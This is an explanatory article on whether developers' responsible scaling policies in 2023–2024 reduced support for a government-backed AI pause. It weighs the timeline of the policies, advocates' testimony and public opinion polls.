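# Would governments have taken up an AI pause in 2023 and 2024 if developers had offered no scaling policies?

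## The pause proposals, the scaling policies and the counterfactual

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a government-backed halt, temporary or indefinite, to the training of AI systems beyond a stated level of capability. Campaigners called for one in March 2023, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the most capable language models in the world. That September, a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) published the first scaling policy, a promise to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to hold back if matching safeguards were not ready. Other developers followed, and no law enforced these promises at the time. No government adopted a pause in 2023 or 2024, and some advocates of a pause partly blame the scaling policies.

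### What the campaigners asked for

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, Elon Musk among the first, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to oversee, while developers worked with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

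The requested pause was narrower than its reputation suggests, since it did not cover other AI research or any system already on the market, as the organisers explained nine days later in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The signatories also named no statute, no enforcing agency and no test for deciding when a system counted as more powerful than GPT-4, so a government that wanted to act would have had to design the moratorium itself. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, complained that there were "no literal proposals" in the letter. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*, the news article of 30 March 2023 that quoted him, reported that few people in the technology world expected either a voluntary slowdown or a government-mandated one any time soon.

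Other campaigners wanted a halt with no end date. In an essay of October 2023, Leahy and Gabe wrote that in a saner world "all AGI progress should have already stopped", and put the chance that everyone dies if it continues at more than 10%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a further statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. The letter's pause would have ended after six months, whereas these later proposals end only when someone judges that a condition holds. A legislator could reasonably have favoured a six-month pause and rejected an open-ended one.

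### How a scaling policy works

ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests models for dangerous capabilities, developed the general scheme for scaling policies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five parts of a good policy: limits (which test results would make further scaling unsafe), protections (what safeguards the developer needs), evaluation (how the developer will catch warning signs), response (whether it is prepared to pause) and accountability (how outsiders can check that it follows the policy).

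Anthropic published the first such policy, version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the American biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens, and placed Anthropic's own Claude 2 at level 2. A model reached level 3 if, among other things, access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic had in mind events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

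The matching safeguard is security for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to ensure that attackers without state backing were unlikely to steal the weights and that theft would be expensive even for states. Refusals trained into the model could not replace this security, because a thief could probably remove them for less than 1% of the original training cost.

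Anthropic promised to test for level 3 capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at the level of real concern, so a model that crossed the trigger point just after one test would still have a 1.5-fold margin at the next. If a model triggered the tests, Anthropic could continue training if the required security was already in place. Otherwise it had to pause and study the model. It could resume with new tests if the old ones proved too cautious, but if the danger was real, it had to wait until the security was ready. Before Anthropic could release the model to customers, experts also had to try and fail to get catastrophic help from it.

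A scaling policy therefore does contain a pause. *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) says that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when capabilities outrun safety procedures. But this pause binds one firm and begins only after a result from tests that the firm runs itself. Anthropic's board could amend the rules after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the policy envisaged loosening them substantially in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state. The signatories of the March letter wanted every leading laboratory to stop at once, whatever its tests showed.

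### The order of events

- 22 March 2023: date of the open letter.
- 21 July 2023: seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, make the pledges set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more join on 12 September.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's policy takes effect. ARC Evals publishes its general scheme a week later.
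- 1–2 November 2023: governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appears. OpenAI promises to deploy only models whose risk it scores "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to develop further only those at "high" or lower.
- 17 May 2024: Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, present Google DeepMind's version, with "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.
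- 21–22 May 2024: at the Seoul summit, more companies promise to write frameworks of this kind.

The first scaling policy came 181 days after the letter, almost exactly the six months the signatories had asked for. Nearly all of the proposed pause could have passed before any developer had a scaling policy to offer in its place. This interval is the closest thing to a natural control period in the history.

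### The charge and its two counterfactuals

The preemption charge is that scaling policies forestalled a government pause by lowering the demand for one. Officials, voters and safety advocates who might have pressed for a halt settled for companies' promises, on this view, because the promises made continued scaling look acceptable. (The word has a second use in American debates, for federal law that overrides state law; the charge has nothing to do with that.)

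A narrow version of the counterfactual removes only the scaling policies: Anthropic's document, the ARC Evals scheme, the OpenAI and DeepMind frameworks, and the promises made in Seoul to write more of them. It keeps the White House commitments, which covered security testing before release, protection of model weights, marking of AI-generated content and public reporting, but included no capability threshold and no undertaking to stop training. An official inclined to accept promises instead of law would still have had promises from fifteen companies. Scaling policies could therefore have made the difference only if their thresholds and conditional pause satisfied someone whom the earlier pledges had not.

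A wide version of the counterfactual removes all voluntary commitments. This is a much bigger change and harder to picture, since the White House itself convened the companies. Either officials never asked for pledges or the companies refused to give them. The outcome would depend on which happened, because an open refusal could well have increased support for legislation. Evidence that voluntary commitments in general took pressure off the industry would support only the wide version of the charge. Campaigners' complaint is about scaling policies, so it should be judged by the narrow version.

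Even the narrow version is less simple than it looks, because politicians were also discussing responsible scaling. METR pointed out that a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, then the British science secretary, had discussed it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic welcomed the fact that ministers were already advocating the approach. Some officials might have kept recommending scaling policies even if no developer had published one.

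### Five steps of traction

"Taken up" can mean anything from a question in parliament to a treaty. A proposal's traction with governments can be placed on five steps:

1. Officials discuss it, if only to reject it.
2. Officials with some say over policy endorse it.
3. A legislator introduces it as a bill.
4. One government adopts it.
5. Several governments agree on it.

A law that requires developers to test their models and report the results, however strict, counts as a pause on this scale only if it also halts training beyond some stated level. The March letter's pause would include "all key actors" and so need more than one government, which points to the top of the scale.

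Scaling policies may have reduced endorsements of a pause without preventing a law. A campaigner who lost a sympathetic minister's support because of them in late 2023 would have a real grievance, even if no parliament would ever have voted for a halt. But a law faces more obstacles than an endorsement does, so it takes more evidence to show that scaling policies were the decisive one.

### Four channels

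Scaling policies could have prevented a pause by satisfying officials who would otherwise have acted. If so, some officials must have been open to a pause before the first policy was published on 19 September 2023, and they should have lost interest afterwards and cited the policies as a reason. Interest should also have revived whenever a developer weakened its commitments. If the policies did not prevent a pause, officials should have rejected one before any scaling policy existed, on grounds such as competition with China or the technology's benefits, and kept giving the same grounds later.

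Scaling policies could also have made a pause less likely by reassuring the public, but this effect is less direct because voters have to hear of a policy before it can reassure them. The first version of Anthropic's policy is a technical document of more than twenty pages, and the company told customers that it would not alter current uses of Claude. If the policies did reassure the public, support for a pause should have fallen after September 2023, most of all among people who knew about them. Survey respondents who read about company pledges should also ask for less regulation than those who do not. Steady support through the autumn, together with widespread ignorance of the policies, would count against this explanation, as would evidence that public support had little influence on governments.

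The most personal part of the charge is that scaling policies divided advocates. Leahy and Gabe complained that people they approached had come to see them as a minority voice, because others who worried about AI had publicly endorsed scaling policies while keeping quiet about their wish for a halt. Some of the published material does set scaling policies against a pause. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices*, the first version of the general scheme, called the policies "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who seek moratoriums and people who think it too early to worry. After criticism from readers, the group revised the page on 26 October 2023 to say that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause advocacy lacked a coherent policy position and that scaling policies urgently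 needed public support.

None of this yet shows that scaling policies drew supporters away from a pause. Evidence for that charge would have to identify people or organisations that would have campaigned for a halt but worked for scaling policies instead, and officials who noticed the split and acted on it. If the charge is false, most supporters of scaling policies will turn out to have doubted a pause beforehand. Critics of AI quarrelled over the letter from its first week, as Axios reported, but largely along a different line, with people worried about catastrophe on one side and people worried about present harms such as bias on the other. The charge concerns a later split among those worried about catastrophe.

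Finally, the policies gave lawmakers text they could use for a milder law. Requiring developers to publish and follow a safety framework is easier when several have already written one, and Anthropic hoped that its policy would offer "useful inspiration to policymakers". Voluntary policies and the frameworks required by law have since converged. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, among other rules. Yet lawmakers would have borrowed from scaling policies whether or not the charge is true. METR presented the policies as a testbed for regulation, and if that is how they worked, the alternative to a mild law may have been no law. A bill or serious draft that contained a halt, and whose sponsors replaced the halt with scaling-policy language, would support the charge, but if no such draft existed, the milder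 text did not displace a halt.

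## Testimony from advocates: did scaling policies weaken the call for a pause?

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, people who had devised, defended or attacked scaling policies argued about them on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers debate strategy. Their posts are the most direct testimony on whether the policies divided people who might have campaigned for a pause. Nearly all the main participants had a stake in the argument, and none was a government official deciding whether to act.

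### The campaigners' complaint

On 24 October, five weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused the AI safety community of making their work harder. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) drew on conversations about a moratorium with investors, politicians, business contacts and safety researchers. Too many of these people, they wrote, reasoned that a halt would be good but is infeasible, that anyone who asks for it loses credibility, and that it is therefore better to press for something feasible and keep quiet about the rest.

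Leahy and Gabe say scaling policies made this worse because public praise for the policies convinced listeners that most experts saw an acceptable way to keep scaling, which is easier to support than a stop. They say developers then "use this against us when we talk to people".

This testimony is first-hand but lacks detail. The two men heard "many times" that they were a minority voice, but they do not say who said this, when or where. They had met politicians, but they do not attribute the remark to any of them or describe an official who favoured a halt and then changed position. Their account is decent evidence that the policies gave opponents of a pause a useful argument, but it does not show whether that argument changed any government's decision.

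Their claim about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is easier to check. On the Logan Bartlett podcast of 6 October 2023, Amodei explained his company's scaling policy by describing two extremes. One was to build and release AI as fast as possible. He had some sympathy for the opposite camp, which finds the technology frightening, but he called a pause the most extreme version of its view and said it "doesn't make much sense to me either". So Amodei did use the policy to make a pause look extreme, less than three weeks after Anthropic published it. ARC Evals' phrase "pragmatic middle ground" had a similar effect.

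Leahy had his own interest in the dispute. Before the summit, a group called Control AI campaigned against scaling policies and sent a truck around Parliament Square in London with the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". A video on the truck showed Paul Christiano, who headed the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, giving his estimates of the risk. Control AI did not at first say on its website who ran the campaign. It later named its director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, Leahy's company. Eric Neyman, who raised the matter in the comments on Leahy and Alfour's post, worked for Christiano and so was not neutral either.

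Eli Tyre, another commenter but a less involved one, gave the complaint some support. He had interviewed people in or near AI policy jobs while evaluating grants. He thought many of them said true things but left out beliefs that would sound too strange, for instance by citing bioweapons as a reason for regulation without mentioning an AI takeover. But Tyre was describing a general habit of caution and did not trace it to scaling policies.

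There are signs of the same habit before September 2023. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then turned to jobs. Altman answered about jobs too. When another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear, Altman spoke of "significant harm to the world". As a developer, Altman had commercial reasons for caution, but the episode illustrates how people who had described extinction risk elsewhere could soften it in front of legislators even when they had no scaling policy to point to.

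### The fear that policymakers would be misled

Simeon Campos objected to the content of scaling policies. He compared them with ISO 31000, an international risk management standard under which an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, searches systematically for hazards, estimates their likelihood and severity, and reduces the risks to within that limit. He argued that scaling policies skip the first step: they name capabilities that would trigger safeguards but do not state how likely a disaster of a given size may be before the risk is unacceptable, so nobody can tell whether a model below the trigger is safe enough. He also criticised the clause that lets a developer continue if a less careful rival is about to overtake it, because every company believes it is more responsible than its rivals.

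Campos therefore predicted that developers would promote weak versions of the policies by arguing that a pause was unrealistic. Officials would find it hard to tell weak versions from strong ones and would probably accept the weak ones, which seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. He wanted the documents renamed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and thought governments should build on established risk management instead. Campos had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies, so he was recommending his own field. His forecast is also about which rules governments would choose. The rules he favored would still not have been a moratorium, although he thought strict ones could stop some projects.

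A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* feared that policymakers would come to view scaling policies too favourably. The commenter also argued that a moratorium becomes a little less realistic each time a respected group such as Anthropic or ARC calls it unrealistic. This is plausible, especially for officials who rely on a small circle of technical advisers. However, the commenter was describing a worry about the future, and was not yet convinced that anyone intended to dilute the debate.

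### What the defenders wanted

The three best-known defenders of scaling policies all said they would welcome some kind of halt, but they differed on which kind and whether to ask for it.

The harshest passage in the essay accused Christiano of the "loudest silence", but he had written up his views the week before and linked to them in reply. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) stated that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation and that a competent state would already be regulating. He thought a durable, global and well-enforced pause that also covered computing hardware production would reduce risk more than scaling policies could. He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, because chip makers would keep producing hardware, developers could catch up very quickly when the pause ended, and some work would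 move to countries with laxer rules.

Christiano also wrote that in most settings where he had seen people discuss voluntary scaling policies, the likely alternative was less action. He expected the policies to make regulation easier by supplying information about existing practice and legitimising serious precautions, and he would have had "significant reservations" if he had expected them to make it harder. He admitted that he was no expert on policy and relied partly on the impressions of people who were. He also headed the organisation where the scheme originated, which gave him a reason to think well of it. He wanted governments to require further protective measures before developers trained larger models, which suggests that without the scheme he would have supported something closer to licensing than to a moratorium.

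Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had helped draft the company's scaling policy. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask developers and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. Developers would first promise to stop at stated capability levels and resume only after meeting stated safety targets, and governments would later make such promises compulsory. He praised pause campaigners for building public support, though he complained that their demand was too vague.

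Several readers rejected this reasoning. One answered that the March letter had asked for something definite. Another wanted a pause to end when scientists understood how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction, a condition that nobody could yet turn into a test. A third thought the order of events mattered more than the wording. The letter proposed stopping development while experts and governments wrote the rules, whereas Hubinger's proposal would require them to write the rules while development continued.

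In the comments on Leahy and Alfour's post, Hubinger said that if he had a magic button that would stop all progress towards AGI for 50 years, he would "absolutely press that button". The admission is more believable because it was awkward for his employer, Anthropic. It also supports part of the complaint, since a prominent supporter of scaling policies wanted a halt but saw no great need for people like him to say so publicly. To explain why he would not campaign for one, he compared the issue with climate change. He thought scientists had helped by telling the public that the danger was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had harmed the cause. He expected a demand for a generic pause to do similar harm, an objection that would have applied whether or not Anthropic had a scaling policy.

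Holden Karnofsky came closest to supporting both a pause and scaling policies. He then worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest through her in Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky (2026) later explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was one of the originators of scaling policies and had worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch them. In a post in autumn 2023, he wrote that the world would pause immediately if the decision were his. That pause would cover research on more capable general AI, investment in that research, and the most useful hardware.

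He doubted that advocacy would produce such a pause and worried about getting a partial one. He thought a moratorium would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support and set the limit near the most capable models of the day, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought it would be bad if it rested on executive orders, with patchy enforcement and a good chance that the next president would cancel it. Because of this uncertainty, he had no settled view on which policy to campaign for, though he thought someone should be trying to win a pause. He published the post partly so nobody would mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition.

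Karnofsky argued that scaling policies could attract people who would never support an immediate halt, including those who thought the danger was remote and those who mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead. Such people might still agree that developers should stop under certain conditions. If he was right, the policies could have enlarged the group willing to consider a pause. He thought the risk that governments would treat the companies' promises as sufficient was fairly low. He expected legislators to treat the promises as a minimum if political support for strict rules was strong, and considered the promises better than nothing if it was weak.

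This argument takes the level of political support as given, as defenders of the policies mostly did. They asked what was worth having in the existing political climate. Their critics thought the policies, and the way companies talked about them, were changing that climate. The two sides disagreed about how officials and voters respond to experts, and neither offered evidence from officials or voters to settle it.

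### Would supporters otherwise have campaigned for a pause?

Other comments from autumn 2023 suggest that many safety researchers had doubts about a pause, and that these doubts did not depend on scaling policies. Ryan Greenblatt, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups under attack, was unsure of the value of a pause on scaling unless it also stopped most production of advanced chips, which he thought would be extremely hard to achieve. He said that if he ran the United States, he would slow scaling considerably but focus on safety standards similar to scaling policies. According to Seth Herd, serious safety researchers commonly thought that humanity should stop but could not, and that a failed attempt might increase the danger, so they did not know what to advocate.

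Campos recalled that on the eve of the March letter, one of the most senior people working on AI governance and catastrophic risk was explaining that writing it was stupid and would make later policy work much more difficult. This is one man's memory of an unnamed person, but as a critic of scaling policies, Campos had no reason to date the quarrel too early. His account places it about six months before Anthropic published its scaling policy. At least part of the division that Leahy and Alfour met in October therefore existed before any scaling policy could have caused it.

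There is a stronger case that scaling policies diverted money and staff. In 2026, one critic in the discussion of Karnofsky's post estimated that about 60% of the safety field's talent and funding had moved to plans that combined capability tests with conditional promises. The figure was an impression, and another participant thought the critic had overstated the shift. A participant speaking for METR said that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical safety before joining. Someone else replied by listing 14 staff who had long been part of the safety community and would probably have been working on a related project otherwise.

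Even if the 60% figure is right, it refers mostly to researchers and grants, and few of them would have gone to a campaign for a moratorium. In 2023 the critic himself preferred to persuade policymakers to slow progress directly, mainly by limiting the computing power available for training. He thought a short pause would do little by itself, and would have supported one chiefly because it made later pauses more likely. A government could turn a cap on computing power into a moratorium by setting it low enough. On this evidence, scaling policies more likely displaced work on such limits than a mass campaign for an immediate halt.

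### Would a united front have mattered?

Leahy and Alfour imagined what would happen if the community spoke plainly. ARC and Open Philanthropy would issue a press release saying that in a sane world all progress towards AGI would stop. Safety staff at the developers would repeat the message, as would company leaders who believed it. Coordinated opposition to the developers would follow. Such a statement from prominent insiders could well have made it easier for an official to endorse a pause, and it would have removed the developers' argument that most experts disagreed.

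It would also have required people to agree on more than they did. One reader of Leahy and Gabe's version asked whether most staff at Open Philanthropy or on the developers' safety teams believed the proposed statement, since someone who assumed they did could mistake disagreement for dishonesty. Greenblatt said that many of the people under attack thought measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. Another reader objected to the word "lying", arguing that someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, provided they do not conceal their preference.

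Commenters also disagreed about whether unity is good strategy. One saw Leahy and Alfour as a "radical flank", the more extreme wing of a movement, whose demands can make the moderates look reasonable. But an extreme wing may also discredit everyone associated with it. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. The experiments kept the description of a moderate group constant and varied the radical group that appeared beside it. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence, but not when only their aims were radical. The tactics had this effect because they made the moderates seem less radical, and participants identified with them more.

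Pause campaigners in 2023 had a radical aim but used mostly conventional methods, such as open letters, essays and a truck with a video screen. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that the campaigners helped or harmed the supporters of scaling policies much. The preemption charge concerns the reverse effect, that a moderate proposal reduced support for a radical one. Simpson and colleagues could not measure that effect because they did not vary the moderate group. Their participants were also members of the public, whereas an official choosing between two proposals has to consider lobbying, cost and the chance of passing a law.

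### Later reassessments

By 2025 some people had become less sympathetic to scaling policies. One commenter who returned to Hubinger's post at the start of that year thought the plan looked worse than it had in 2023, partly because the political climate made lasting regulation less likely. The commenter did not consider voluntary policies "pauses done right", but thought policies backed by international regulation might have been.

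The argument resumed in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its apparent promise to pause on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the reason Anthropic gave as a collective action problem among developers. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025, wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum version of his post that he took "significant responsibility" for the change. The newsletter writer Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky now said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had wanted the policies to make developers work harder on safeguards, give regulators something to build on, and create agreement about the risks.

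Some readers remembered it differently. The critic who gave the 60% estimate said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another reader said that many people had relied on the promise to pause and made career decisions because of it. Someone who believed that a leading developer would stop at the danger point had less reason to campaign for a law requiring it to, so this is the closest the testimony comes to identifying people whom a scaling policy diverted from pause advocacy. But a defender of the revision replied that they had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had made plans based on it. None of the critics described a particular person who had given up pause advocacy.

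Participants also disagreed about what to conclude from the lack of regulation. Karnofsky had hoped that scaling policies would help build a consensus for rules strong enough to keep risks low, and he was disappointed by how little interest there had been. A defender of the original strategy, who had seen roughly no appetite for slowing down immediately, thought the lack of interest weakened the case for scaling policies but weakened the case for "pause now" movements even more. One critic replied that political will does not arise by itself, and that Amodei had helped to weaken it by dismissing a pause in his public writing. The critic wanted him to say plainly that a pause was possible and desirable.

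## Polls on an AI pause and how much they could move governments

Pollsters began asking the public about a pause within two weeks of the March letter, mostly in the United States. Their results are relevant to whether support fell once scaling policies appeared and whether public support could have moved a government.

### How many people wanted a pause?

The best poll result for campaigners is 69% support for a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", from a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023. Before asking the question, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". 41% strongly supported a pause and 28% somewhat supported one, while 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

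That question gave only the signatories' side. To see how much this mattered, YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April and randomly gave each one of three versions of the question. One repeated the original wording, another added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, and the third gave no arguments.

Other organisations changed the proposal or the possible answers as well as the arguments. Rethink Priorities, a research group, told 2,444 adults in April that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not, and allowed a neutral answer. In July the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates caution, hired YouGov to ask 1,001 voters about a legally binding pause. The Existential Risk Observatory, another group that favours caution, asked 300 volunteers about something close to the letter's proposal,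 whether the US government should impose a moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 if the laboratories did not quickly pause by themselves. They could answer yes, no or maybe.

| Pollster and date (2023) | What respondents considered | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Six-month pause, with the signatories' warning | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same words | 61% | 19% | 20% |
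| YouGov, 7–11 April | Six-month pause, with both sides' arguments | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Six-month pause, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Pause on some AI research, with both sides' views | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| AIPI, 18–21 July | "Legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April | Government moratorium beyond GPT-4 | 22% | 44% | 34% |

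In YouGov's experiment, the choice of arguments made a difference of at most four points, which is within the sampling error for groups of about 330 people. The gap was larger between the two polls that used the same wording, with support eight points lower in the second, about a week after the first. The second sample was much smaller and excluded non-citizens, and its members had already answered questions about human extinction. Whatever the reason for the drop, support in polls can shift by eight points without a change in wording or a scaling policy.

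The answer options seem to have mattered more. About a fifth of YouGov's respondents were unsure, and when Rethink Priorities added a neutral option, 20% chose it and another 4% said they did not know. When the Existential Risk Observatory offered "maybe" as an answer, a third of its volunteers chose it and fewer than a quarter said yes. Its sample was small and not presented as nationally representative, and a commenter pointed out that users of Prolific, the website that supplied the volunteers, are more liberal and educated than Americans in general. Even so, the result suggests that much of the support in other polls was tentative. A review published by Brookings, covering 218 studies of opinion on AI, concluded that many people hold mixed or even inconsistent views.

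The questions also differ on how a pause would come about. YouGov and Rethink Priorities left this open, so a respondent could have said yes while imagining that companies would stop voluntarily. AIPI's question is the only one in a national sample that mentions legal force, and just under half of voters supported it. Among Republicans, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one, according to AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes, International Standards*, so a pause was not yet a partisan issue.

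The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wanted action on AI, yet it recorded less support than YouGov did, so sponsor bias does not explain the high figures. The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the publicity. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and only 8% preferred speeding it up. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, lists each question separately. On the question where 72% wanted to slow down, 12% wanted to go faster. The 8% seems to come from another question, on which 82% preferred to "go slowly and deliberately" after reading short arguments.

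Support for slowing down also falls when a poll lets people choose the current pace. On 19 March 2023, three days before the date on the letter, the polling firm Public First found that 33% of 2,052 Americans wanted to slow AI development, 11% wanted to accelerate it and 39% wanted to continue at about the same pace. In the same poll, 24% called a ban on new AI research a good idea and 48% called it a bad one. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a later survey that year in which 49% called the pace of development too fast, 30% thought it was fine and 2.5% called it too slow.

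In 2023, between half and three-fifths of Americans would probably have accepted a temporary pause, about half would have accepted a compulsory one, and far fewer wanted research to end. That was substantial support for a proposal that was a few months old, but milder laws were more popular. In AIPI's July poll, 64% supported and 13% opposed requiring licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models, and 65% wanted developers to demonstrate that such models were safe before releasing them. Respondents read brief arguments before answering those questions, so the comparison with the pause is imperfect. Still, two months before the first scaling policy appeared, politicians looking for a popular response to fears about AI had more popular options than a moratorium.

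British polls provide less evidence about support for a pause. Axios' *Exclusive poll*, an article on AIPI's first results, also cited a survey in which 62% of British adults wanted laws and regulations on AI. YouGov recorded a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, but only 17% said their first thoughts about AI concerned an apocalypse. In another YouGov survey, 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate the technology. These figures show worry and distrust, but they do not show whether, as ministers prepared for Bletchley, the public wanted AI development to stop.

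### Did support fall after the first scaling policy?

The best way to test whether Anthropic's policy changed public support for a pause would be to compare answers to the same question before and after the policy took effect on 19 September 2023. YouGov asked a suitable question about a six-month pause. In April, 57% supported the pause when the question gave no arguments. AI Impacts lists 56% support and 20% opposition in June, and 58% support and 19% opposition in late August, so support was steady for nearly five months. But the last of these polls came about three weeks before the policy took effect, and AI Impacts lists no later repeat, so the series can't show whether support changed afterwards.

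Two other YouGov questions do cover both periods. One asks whether AI should be more or less regulated. In August 2023, 52% of adult citizens wanted much more regulation and 26% wanted somewhat more, for a total of 78%. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens the same question between 31 March and 2 April 2026, the figures were 48% and 27%, for a total of 75%. The three-point difference is smaller than the later poll's margin of error. Demand for regulation barely changed over more than two years of scaling policies, though someone can want regulation without wanting a pause.

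YouGov also asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) repeated the question in a poll of 1,989 adults on 20 November, two months after Anthropic published its scaling policy and less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, and 43% were concerned. The share who were very concerned hardly changed. The three-point drop in overall concern is hard to interpret because answers to the pause question had moved by eight points in a week.

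Concern fell more clearly later, to 36% in the week from 27 November to 3 December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, a trade site's report of a YouGov survey. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks in the meantime, so this decline is the best evidence in the polls for the idea that company promises calmed people. The rest of the series fits that idea badly. YouGov put concern at 37% in March 2025, but YouGov (2025) found it back at 43% in June, and by spring 2026 it had reached 45%. The frameworks were still in place during most of this rise. Much of it also happened before February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its apparent promise to pause, so broken promises cannot explain it either.

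The people most likely to have heard of a scaling policy also show no sign of being reassured. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. People may overrate their knowledge, and those who worry about AI may read more about it. Still, if learning about developers' safety plans usually put people at ease, one would expect those who know more about AI to be less concerned.

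Supporters of the preemption charge could also draw on polls from 2024. In late June, AIPI asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be first to extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, told the magazine that voters did not see stopping AI development as an option and overwhelmingly wanted a middle course of development with guardrails. Supporters of the charge could argue that scaling policies helped make this middle course seem available.

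However, voters had preferred guardrails to a pause in AIPI's July 2023 poll and had rejected a research ban in Public First's March 2023 poll. Colson's description also leaves out his own organisation's earlier finding that 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans thought American policy should try to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. Voters who want that could be open to a halt at some point, even if they dislike stopping now.

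Pollsters asked about a pause again in 2025. Between 30 July and 4 August, the survey firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67% in favour, 16% against and 17% unsure. In October, Future of Life Institute (2025) published a survey in which just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety is proven. The institute organised the pause letter and so had an interest in a high number, but Verasight's result was very close.

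Neither question is directly comparable with the 2023 series, so one cannot conclude that support rose by ten points. A pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks may sound more reasonable than one on "some kinds of AI development", and both questions tied the end of the pause to a condition that many respondents would like anyway. Verasight also mentioned that some experts had proposed the idea and gave no opposing view. Still, it would be hard to argue that scaling policies made the public unwilling to consider a halt, since about two-thirds backed one nearly two years after the first policy.

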